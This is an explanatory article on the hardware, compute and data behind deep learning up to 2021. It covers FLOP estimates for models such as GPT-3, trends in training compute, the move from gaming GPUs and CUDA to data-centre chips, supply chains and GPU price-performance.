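# Supply chains and economics of the hardware and data behind deep learning before 2022

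## What did deep learning consume, and where did it come from?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means searching for parameter values that make the formula's output useful, such as the right label for a photograph or a good guess at the next word of a sentence. Between about 2009 and the end of 2021, researchers scaled this method from small university experiments to language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They used text that people had put online for their own reasons and chips from an industry that made its money mainly from games, phones and computers.

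That history leaves open whether the field's growth was limited by the supply of chips and text, by its budgets, or by what its members thought worth trying. Answering this economic question requires quantities, and the most useful one to start with is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

### What training involves

The layers of a network run in sequence. Each multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of parameters (a matrix), applies a simple function to every result and passes on the new list. In a language model, the lists represent tokens, which are units of text about three quarters of an English word long, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

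Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The computer runs a batch of examples forward through the layers and measures how wrong the predictions are. It then works backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Almost all of this computation is matrix multiplication. To get each number in a layer's output, the computer multiplies every incoming number by a separate parameter and adds up the products. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others therefore needs a million multiplications and about a million additions, while the simple function that follows is applied to only 1,000 numbers. None of the 1,000 sums depends on any other, so a chip with many small arithmetic units can work on them at the same time. The graphics processing unit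 (GPU) is such a chip, which engineers first built to draw video games.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for each one on the way forward: one to find how the layer's parameters affected the error, and another to find how its inputs did, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. That adds 4 FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out this count for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models since 2018:

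training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives 174.6 billion parameters (usually rounded to 175 billion) and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3.00 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine doing 10¹⁵ FLOP every second without a pause would need 3,640 days for that, or ten years.

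The rule omits part of the computation in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of the omitted part to the rest is the length of the text window divided by 12 times the width of the layers. For GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens and layers 12,288 numbers wide, that is about 1.4%. The omission matters more in small models. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, reports that attention took 39% of chip time in a 417-million-parameter model and 8% in Gopher.

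The estimate is further off in two other cases. In sparse models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so using the full parameter count greatly overstates the compute. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that Google's sparse model GShard needed about 45 times fewer processor-years than GPT-3, though it had over three times as many parameters. The second case arises when engineers save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 8 instead of 6. DeepMind's team counted this extra third in Gopher's total, which probably explains why one published figure for Gopher is 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and another is 6.3 × 10²³. Researchers still use the factor of 6 for dense models,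 which use every parameter for every token, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

### How fast training compute grew

Few papers before 2020 stated their training compute, so most figures are later estimates. If a paper describes its network fully, one can count the operations. If not, one can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and a guess at utilisation, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, used both methods for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012. The operation count multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 passes through them, 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, and 6. The timing estimate was based on two gaming cards running for five to six days at an assumed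 33% utilisation. Both methods gave about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The 6 in that count has the same origin as the 6 in the language rule, but here it multiplies steps rather than parameters. An image network applies each filter at many places in the picture, so 6 × parameters × images would underestimate AlexNet's training compute by more than a factor of ten.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled the fullest early record of training compute in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. It covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, chosen for citations, historical importance, record results or notable use. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, multiplying by about 1.5 each year. This was roughly the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years. After 2010, training compute doubled about every 6 months (95% interval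 4.3 to 9.0 months), multiplying by about 4 each year.

Sevilla and colleagues also saw a separate group of very large, company-funded models, starting in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. These models used 10 to 100 times more compute than the existing trend would have predicted, but compute within the group then grew more slowly, doubling about every 10 months. This is the least certain of the three findings because it rests on 16 models that the researchers first picked out by eye. The estimated growth rate is reasonably stable, since loosening the cut-off to admit 32 models moved the doubling time only to 11.6 months. However, the researchers say they are not confident that the large models form a separate category.

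OpenAI's analysis of about 15 systems had found much faster growth, with training compute doubling every 3.4 months from 2012 and rising 300,000-fold in total. Sevilla's team got a similar doubling time, 3.7 months, from 31 models when they limited their own data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017. The results differ because of the years after 2017, which can be read in two ways. Perhaps a single trend slowed. Or perhaps OpenAI had drawn one line through both ordinary models and the new giant corporate models, whose compute had jumped to a higher level just as OpenAI's data ended. Sevilla's team prefer the second reading because, without the giant models, compute doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it.

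OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was a poor predictor of later growth in training compute. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, the last system named in the title of OpenAI's analysis. Doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run should have grown almost 600-fold over those 31 months, but by estimates at the time, GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Even that comparison is uncertain, because the estimate for AlphaGo Zero has changed. Epoch AI, a research group that Sevilla and several co-authors later founded, used to put it above 10²³ FLOP but now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, without giving a reason. The most likely reason is a change in whether to count the games that the program played against itself to produce training data, which took most of the computation. On the lower figure, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months.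 The evidence for rapid early growth does not depend on AlphaGo Zero, though. The same list shows a 14,000-fold rise in the four years from AlexNet to Google's 2016 translation system, a doubling every 3.5 months.

The table uses Epoch AI's list. Epoch rates its most confident entries as accurate to within a factor of three, and others only to within a factor of ten or thirty.

| Model | Developer | Date | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
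|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | Sept 2012 | Images | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| VGG16 | University of Oxford | Sept 2014 | Images | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 26 |
| AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | Jan 2016 | Go | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| GNMT | Google | Sept 2016 | Translation | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 14,000 |
| Transformer | Google | June 2017 | Translation | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 16 |
| BERT-Large | Google | Oct 2018 | Language | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 600 |
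| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Feb 2019 | Language | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| T5-11B | Google | Oct 2019 | Language | 3.3 × 10²² | 70,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | Language | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, NVIDIA | Oct 2021 | Language | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 million |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | Language | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 million |

New ideas did not require the largest machines until they were scaled up. Google trained the original Transformer with about a thousandth of the compute it had used for its own translation system nine months earlier, and every model below the Transformer in the table uses its design.

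Most of the growth in training compute came from buying or renting more chips. According to Epoch AI, GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 chips and AlexNet on two, a 5,000-fold increase. Each GPT-3 chip did about 130 times as much arithmetic over the whole run as each AlexNet chip, through higher speed, longer training and any change in utilisation. In 2018, OpenAI had already credited the trend mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

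### From chip design to training run

Making and running the V100, the GPU on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, involved six kinds of business. NVIDIA, a Californian company, designed the chip but owned no chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), made the processors using its 12-nanometre process, a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. It made them on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across that each carry many copies of a chip. South Korean memory makers, chiefly Samsung and SK Hynix, supplied high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that send data to the processor quickly. TSMC then joined processor and memory on a single silicon base, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers put several finished GPUs, often eight, into one machine with ordinary processors and network equipment. A cloud company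 or a laboratory then bought the servers, housed them and supplied the power. For GPT-3 this was Microsoft, through its Azure cloud service, and the training run used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity.

Google designed its own machine learning chip, the TPU, paid other companies to manufacture it, and kept the chips in its own data centres for its researchers and cloud customers. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, trained Gopher on TPUs for 920 hours at a Google site in Georgia in late 2020. Gaming cards like those used to train AlexNet needed neither stacked memory nor advanced packaging, because they carried ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board. Data-centre GPUs that needed both could run short when either was scarce, even if TSMC had wafers to spare.

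Text had no comparable chain of suppliers. Laboratories took it from Common Crawl (a non-profit archive of web pages), Wikipedia, books, and pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. Kaplan and colleagues kept a linked page only if the link had earned at least three points from other users. The writers had almost always meant their text for human readers, and the laboratories mostly downloaded it without paying them.

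### Three ways an input can limit AI

A laboratory in 2017 might have trained a model a hundred times smaller than the one OpenAI trained in 2020 for any of three reasons: the chips for a larger run did not exist, the laboratory could not afford them, or it could afford them but nobody there expected the larger model to be worth the money.

Each case leaves different evidence. If too few chips exist, buyers with money wait in queues, and a bigger budget only takes hardware away from another buyer. If cost is the limit, chips are available and training runs grow as prices fall or budgets rise. If the limit is how much buyers choose to spend, spending can jump when their expectations change, even if prices and supply stay the same.

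The cases overlap. Scarcity pushes prices up, so a physical shortage can look like a high cost to anyone who is outbid. Whether something is too expensive always depends on the expected result, and it also depends on the buyer, since a sum that would rule out an experiment at a university was a minor expense for Google.

The evidence suggests that from around 2015 to 2018, the compute used to train the largest models depended more on what companies chose to spend than on limits in the hardware. That compute rose 10- to 100-fold in late 2015, but chips did not speed up by that much. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the jump to companies' willingness to spend, though they had no inside knowledge of the budgets. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, which is less than one part in 100,000 of the $1 trillion the world spent each year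 on hardware of all kinds. Most of that $1 trillion bought equipment poorly suited to training neural networks, so it overstates what was available, but the gap is still very wide.

Epoch AI's 2024 review of the trend finds that growth in training compute for the largest models slowed around 2018, to about four times a year. The review tentatively attributes this to hardware limits. Until then experiments had been small compared with the hardware available, but beyond roughly 10²² FLOP developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Sevilla's team had earlier suggested four possible causes for a slowdown: the chip shortage that began in 2020, caps on budgets, the difficulty of engineering very large clusters, and large models that companies never disclosed. The shortage would have limited how many chips there were to buy, and the caps how much developers could spend. Engineering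 skill is also an input, and it takes time to acquire even with money. If companies did leave large models undisclosed, part of the apparent slowdown never happened.

Whether an input was scarce also depends on the time frame. A foundry takes years to build a new factory, so chips that no buyer could get in a given quarter might have been plentiful if someone had ordered the capacity three years earlier.

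## Why did deep learning run on chips made for video games?

In the 2000s, neural network researchers needed fast parallel arithmetic but could not have paid to develop a new chip for it. They used graphics cards, which did much the same arithmetic for video games and which players bought in large enough numbers to pay for successive generations of chips.

### What graphics and training have in common

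Engineers design a general-purpose processor, or CPU, to finish a varied sequence of instructions as quickly as possible. It has a few powerful cores, and control circuits and caches, which keep recently used data close by, take up much of the chip. A GPU has hundreds of simpler cores and devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes a typical one, NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 280 gaming card. It had 240 cores in 30 groups of eight, and they could read the card's memory several times faster than a CPU could read its own. The card kept thousands of small tasks, called threads, in progress at once, and when some had to wait for data, it switched to others that were ready.

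A GPU works well when thousands of threads apply the same instructions to different numbers and read neighbouring places in memory. It works badly when each step depends on the one before, or when the threads need to do different things.

Drawing a game scene suits the GPU's design. The scene consists of triangles, and the GPU represents each corner as a list of four numbers. To find where a corner falls on the screen, it multiplies that list by a 4 × 4 matrix, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. It then calculates a colour for every pixel, largely from weighted sums of light and surface colours. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2 million pixels, so at 60 frames a second the GPU calculates about 124 million pixel colours a second, and it can calculate most of them independently.

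The matrices in a neural network may have thousands of rows instead of four, but the arithmetic is the same. Small rounding errors rarely matter in games or in neural networks, since a player will not notice a slightly wrong shade and training can still succeed when some adjustments are slightly wrong.

### Unified cores and CUDA, 2006–2007

The first graphics chips could do this arithmetic only for graphics. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) describes how that changed. NVIDIA's 1999 chip had one hard-wired unit for corners and another for pixels, and the pixel unit handled only whole numbers. In 2001 the GeForce 3 let programmers write their own short programs for the corners. The Radeon 9700, from NVIDIA's rival ATI, allowed the same for pixels in 2002, using 24-bit numbers with fractional parts, and NVIDIA's GeForce FX raised this to 32 bits. Chip designers made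 these changes to make games look better, but training also required programmable arithmetic on fractional numbers.

Most chips still had separate cores for corners and pixels. Neowin, a technology site, says chipmakers merged the two because of DirectX 10, a new version of Microsoft's interface between games and graphics hardware. DirectX 10 gave corner and pixel programs largely the same functions, so separate circuits would have been redundant. NVIDIA's GeForce 8800 had unified cores, and NVIDIA (2006) advertised it that November as the first unified GPU for DirectX 10.

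In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, which let programmers write for its graphics chips (GPUs) in a version of the C language. Until then, the only way to use a GPU for anything other than graphics was to translate the problem into drawing operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). A few teams had done this for neural networks in 2005 and 2006, with modest speed-ups. NVIDIA did not build CUDA mainly for such work. The early uses listed in the computing magazine ACM Queue include chemistry, physics, sorting and searching, but not neural networks.

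### From weeks to days, 2009–2012

Raina's team at Stanford University used one GTX 280 graphics card to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled examples one layer at a time. The published deep belief networks they listed had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and the team wanted 100 million. Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card was slow, so they kept all the parameters on the card and sent training examples over in large batches. The card trained single layers 13 to 73 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. It cut the training time for a four-layer network of about 100 million parameters from several weeks to around a day.

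The 73-fold speed-up was largely due to the CPU's poor performance on large layers. A layer with 45 million parameters required about 11 times as much work as one with 4.2 million. The GPU took 9 times as long to process a million examples on the larger layer (29 minutes, up from 3), but the CPU took 42 times as long (35 hours, up from 50 minutes). If the CPU had been as efficient on the larger layer as on the smaller one, the speed-up on the larger layer would have been about 19-fold. For networks made of many small matrices, Raina and colleagues measured a speed-up of about tenfold.

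Cireşan and colleagues, at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, used the same model of card to test whether large, deep networks really performed badly or just needed more training. They trained theirs on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with ordinary backpropagation, the backward calculation of errors that researchers had used for decades. They distorted the images slightly on every pass, so the network rarely saw the same one twice. The best network had 12 million parameters and took 114.5 hours to train on the GPU, which ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU. On a CPU, the training would have taken more than six months. The network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record error rate of 0.35%. More complicated methods had reached 0.39%. The team concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

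In 2012 AlexNet applied the same approach to photographs. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each at launch. They gave no figure for the speed-up over a CPU. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

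The two cards had 3 gigabytes of memory each, and the network was too big to fit on one. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to wait for training. Two more cards would have cost only about $1,000 more, but using them would have required more software to divide the network and coordinate the parts.

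### Sixteen thousand processor cores or twelve gaming cards

Google had meanwhile scaled up with CPUs. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a nine-layer network with 1 billion parameters. According to Google, most earlier networks had 1 to 10 million connections. The network trained for three days on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, using 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. After training, one of its artificial neurons responded to human faces and another to cats.

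A team from Stanford and NVIDIA then repeated part of this work with gaming cards. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a similar network of 1.8 billion parameters on three servers, each with four GTX 680 cards. Andrew Ng of Stanford worked on both projects.

Published costs for the two machines vary widely. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), citing the magazine *Wired*, gives about $1 million for Google's and $20,000 for Stanford's. *Accelerating Understanding* (Oberlin, 2014), a slide presentation by an NVIDIA executive, gives $5 million for Google's and $33,000 for the three Stanford servers. The Register almost certainly made a mistake in applying the $20,000 to a larger cluster of 16 servers that Coates's team also used. SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb* priced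 the cards at over $400 each, so the cluster's 64 cards alone would have cost more than $25,600.

| | Google | Stanford, 3 servers | Stanford, 16 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 gaming cards | 64 gaming cards |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | About 2 days | About 3 days |
| Hardware cost | $1–5 million | $20,000–33,000 | Over $25,600 for the cards alone |
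| Power | 600 kW | 4 kW | Not published |
| Best accuracy at detecting faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

On these figures, the GPU machine was 50 to 150 times cheaper. The higher ratio comes from a company that sold GPUs, but even at the lower one, an ordinary university laboratory could afford the experiment.

The saving mattered less to Google because it was using machines in its own data centres. If a $5 million machine lasts three years, three days of its time cost about $14,000, a small sum for Google. By the same calculation, two days on the $33,000 machine cost about $60. A university without such a data centre would have had to buy or rent the whole $5 million machine.

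Faster chips probably explain only part of the saving. Each Stanford card replaced about 1,300 of Google's cores, whereas one older card in Raina's tests did the work of fewer than 150 cores. Much of the rest may have come from not having to coordinate 1,000 machines. CPUs could also train networks quickly in large numbers. Google trained a speech network on a CPU cluster in less than a tenth of the time a single GPU needed.

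The Stanford machine did need special networking. A GPU could calculate the adjustments to 250 million parameters in milliseconds, but copying them to another server over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds. The team therefore connected its servers with InfiniBand, a supercomputer networking technology fast enough to cut the copying time to about a seventh of a second.

When Coates and colleagues used all 16 servers to train a network six times larger, the accuracy of the best neuron fell from 88.2% to 86.5% for faces and from 73.0% to 69.4% for cats. The team suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

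### Gamers paid for the design

A chip's price has to cover the cost of making it and a share of the cost of designing it. The design costs the same whether the company sells a thousand copies or ten million. According to AnandTech's *G80*, the chip in the GeForce 8800 took NVIDIA four years and $475 million to develop. Before manufacturing costs, that would be $47.50 per card if NVIDIA sold 10 million cards, but $47,500 per card if it sold only 10,000 to researchers.

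Early research demand was probably below 10,000 cards. Raina's and Cireşan's teams each reported results from one card, AlexNet used two, and the Stanford cluster had 64.

A simpler chip designed only for neural networks would have cost less to develop. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at Google, cites a typical development cost of $30–80 million over two to three years for recent chips. Spread over 10,000 chips, that would be $3,000–8,000 each before manufacturing, at a time when a gaming card cost $400 to $500. By the time a neural network chip was ready, faster gaming cards would probably have been on sale.

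Several groups built specialised neural-network chips in the 1990s, and Hooker attributes their short lives to the high cost of making custom chips that had no consumer market. Graphics chips had such a market in video games. Gamers' purchases also paid for repeated improvements, so researchers could buy a faster card every year or two despite having contributed little to its design.

### When NVIDIA began to build for neural networks

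CUDA cost NVIDIA money well before neural networks brought in much revenue. The company paid programmers to write and maintain the software, and every gaming card carried some circuits for general computing. NVIDIA reports its research and development spending as a single total, so its accounts do not show how much went to CUDA.

Neural networks were still a minor use of GPUs in early 2014. Oberlin ended with a count of recorded talks from NVIDIA's conferences, which listed 10 on machine learning and AI, 11 each on astronomy and energy exploration, and 24 on computational physics. According to NVIDIA's own history, *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, AI researchers had discovered the company's GPUs by 2011.

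NVIDIA began adapting its chips to neural networks in 2016. That April it announced the Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU that could do 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 32-bit. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, and training can usually tolerate the lost precision. NVIDIA also introduced the DGX-1, a computer with eight of these chips, which SiliconANGLE (2016) described as "aimed squarely at deep learning". It cost $129,000, or about $16,000 per chip including the rest of the machine, far more than the price of a gaming card.

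The V100 followed in 2017 with Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices and add a third in one operation. They gave the chip a peak speed of about 125 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit matrix multiplication, roughly eight times its speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Tensor Cores were of little use to games at the time. NVIDIA was now designing parts of its chips for deep learning, ten years after it released CUDA and five years after AlexNet.

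### Did the hardware choose the winner?

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. A good idea can fail on unsuitable hardware, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the idea was bad.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising. She blames the delay largely on CPUs, which fetch data from memory through a narrow channel and so handle large matrix multiplications badly. Many of the specialised AI computers of the 1980s and 1990s were designed for logic programs rather than neural networks. She calls the eventual arrival of suitable chips, GPUs, a "hardware fluke".

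Much of the history supports her. Cireşan's team set a record with a decades-old algorithm on a new gaming card. Researchers also altered their networks to suit the chips. AlexNet's designers, for example, left out connections between its two halves. Coates's team's first program ran at only 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. The team then rearranged the network so that blocks of neurons took input from the same patch of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 885 billion FLOP/s.

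But Hooker goes too far in writing that training networks with many layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible". Google had trained a nine-layer network on CPUs by 2012. She also understates the hardware that Coates's team needed to match it. She lists two CPU cores and four GPUs, but the team's three servers together had 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs.

One reply to Hooker is that researchers chose GPUs because neural networks already looked promising. Some went to the trouble of writing networks as drawing operations before CUDA existed, which suggests they already believed in the idea. Raina's team looked for hardware that could scale up a method that was already popular, and Google committed 16,000 CPU cores to neural networks without using GPUs. Other methods could also run on GPUs. Raina and colleagues cite a 2008 project that used them for support vector machines, then a leading rival to neural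 networks.

This explains why some researchers tried neural networks on GPUs, but most of the field changed its mind only after seeing results, which cheap computation made possible much sooner. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the computing power a euro could buy grew 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. By a rough calculation, a laboratory with a fixed budget would have waited five to eight years at that pace for CPUs to match the 40-fold speed-up from their GPU. The wait might have been longer, because individual CPU cores were no longer getting faster as quickly as before. A company like Google could have spent more instead of waiting. Games therefore probably brought deep learning forward by some years, especially for universities, but neural networks would have had a good chance of succeeding without them.

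Hooker's warning about the future matters more now that companies design chips for neural networks. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) responds that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for future chips, which creates demand for them. Tensor Cores show that chipmakers respond to demand, but these units sped up matrix multiplication, which existing networks already relied on. Hooker expects this focus on established methods, which are a safer investment because a specialised chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than about three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes a similar risk with hardware optimised for Transformers, since a better kind of text model might lose out if no chips run it efficiently.

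## What did computation cost, and how fast did the price fall?

AlexNet was trained on gaming cards that cost $500 each. Eight years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on far faster data-centre cards that cost about $10,000 each. The usual measure for comparing such chips is price-performance, which is peak speed in FLOP/s divided by purchase price. Between 2006 and 2021, GPU price-performance doubled roughly every two to three years. Training compute grew much faster, so cheaper computation can explain only a small part of its growth.

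### Launch and rental prices

NVIDIA announces list prices for its gaming cards but rarely for its data-centre cards, which companies mostly buy through private deals. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) collects 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for AI chips from public sources, and the table uses its prices for the four data-centre cards. Speeds are theoretical peaks in trillions of FLOP/s, and a dash means the card had no useful 16-bit mode.

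| Card | Launch | Price | 32-bit speed | 16-bit speed | 32-bit, billion FLOP/s per dollar | 16-bit, billion FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (gaming) | Nov 2010 | $499 | 1.6 | – | 3.2 | – |
| GTX 680 (gaming) | Mar 2012 | $499 | 3.1 | – | 6.2 | – |
| K80 (data centre) | Nov 2014 | $5,000 | 8 | – | 1.6 | – |
| P100 (data centre) | June 2016 | $5,699 | 9.3 | 19 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
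| GTX 1080 Ti (gaming) | Mar 2017 | $699 | 11.3 | – | 16 | – |
| V100, 32 GB (data centre) | Mar 2018 | $11,458 | 15.7 | 125 | 1.4 | 11 |
| A100 (data centre) | May 2020 | $15,000 | 19.5 | 312 | 1.3 | 21 |
| RTX 3080 (gaming) | Sept 2020 | $699 | 29.8 | 60 | 43 | 85 |

Gaming cards' 32-bit speed per dollar rose 13-fold from the GTX 580 to the RTX 3080, doubling every 2.6 years. Data-centre cards got slightly worse on the same measure because their prices rose a little faster than their ordinary 32-bit speed. Their buyers gained from 16-bit arithmetic instead, first on the P100 and then, much more, from the Tensor Cores of the V100 and A100. When each data-centre card is measured in its fastest mode, speed per dollar rose 13-fold from the K80 to the A100, in only five and a half years.

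Rental prices followed the same pattern. Amazon's standard hourly price was $1.80 for a whole K80 in 2016, $3.06 for a V100 in 2017 and $4.10 for an A100 in 2020. At peak speed, a dollar of rental bought 16 quadrillion 32-bit operations on the K80 and 17 quadrillion on the A100. In 16-bit arithmetic, a dollar bought 274 quadrillion operations on the A100.

Large customers often paid less than these prices. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that the real price could be well below the public one. They therefore used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment as their best guess at what an AI developer would pay, even for a shorter rental.

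### Two studies of the trend

A handful of cards can mislead, since one unusually good or bad bargain changes the slope. Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted trend lines to their 32-bit price-performance:

| Group | GPUs | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 |
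| Used in notable machine learning papers | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 |
| Best price-performance in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 |

The faster rate for machine learning GPUs may reflect which cards researchers used rather than faster progress in chips. Epoch AI found that the older cards in this group were about average value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. If researchers got better at choosing cards or had more money to spend, the group would improve faster than the market even if the market's rate stayed the same. The difference between 2.07 and 2.46 years is also well within the margin of error. Epoch AI prefers a figure of about 2.5 years and considers anything below two or above three implausible. Earlier studies of GPUs had put the doubling time anywhere from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

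*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster progress, based on 102 data-centre cards that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit, while release prices doubled every 5.03 years.

The estimates differ much less when speed is measured per dollar. In the second study, speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% for 32-bit, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. The 32-bit figure is almost the same as Epoch AI's for all GPUs. Data-centre cards gained speed faster than other cards, but their prices also rose 14.8% a year, which cancelled the advantage.

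The 16-bit figures still differ, mainly because the two teams treat changes in number format differently. NVIDIA's cards had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues start their 16-bit series with the older cards' 32-bit speeds. They switch to 16-bit speeds in 2016 and to Tensor Cores in 2017, and their trend includes both jumps. Epoch AI fitted its own 16-bit trend to 91 GPUs and got a doubling time of 2.3 years. That series uses only 16-bit speeds, so it leaves out any gain from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit.

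Tensor Cores also raise the 32-bit trend in the 2026 study. From the A100 onwards, the study counts TF32, a Tensor Core mode, as 32-bit arithmetic, although the format keeps only 19 bits of each number. This is one reason the study finds steady growth in 32-bit speed per dollar where the table above shows none. The study also includes cheaper data-centre cards and five more years of releases.

Del Sozzo and colleagues reasonably count Tensor Cores, since people who trained neural networks did get the extra speed. But a trend line spreads a sudden gain evenly over the years, and before 2022 the move from 32-bit to 16-bit training could happen only once. A breakdown of the growth in training compute is clearer if it separates this jump from the steady improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates the jump at about 8 to 10 times the 32-bit speed of the same chip.

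Data on later chips suggest that specialised circuits brought more than a one-time gain. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. Performance here is speed multiplied by the length of the numbers, so doubling a chip's speed by halving that length does not count as a gain. Price-performance therefore rose 37-fold over nine years, doubling about every 1.7 years.

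All of these rates depend on imperfect price data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found no reliable release price for about a third of their cards and left those out of the per-dollar results. They also did not adjust for inflation, so their figures somewhat overstate real price increases and understate real gains per dollar.

### Why data-centre cards cost so much more

NVIDIA's P100 data-centre card cost eight times as much as its GTX 1080 Ti gaming card from the same generation, and was slower at 32-bit arithmetic. This was an extreme case of a general pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the gaming cards in its sample kept up with the price-performance trend for all GPUs, while data-centre cards were on average about 2.5 times worse than the trend.

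Some of the extra money paid for faster memory and faster connections between chips. High-bandwidth memory let the P100 read data at up to 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the best data-centre card of the previous generation. The P100 and V100 also came in versions with NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips, which is several times faster than the standard connection inside a computer. Price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar doesn't account for either feature, though both matter when thousands of chips train one model.

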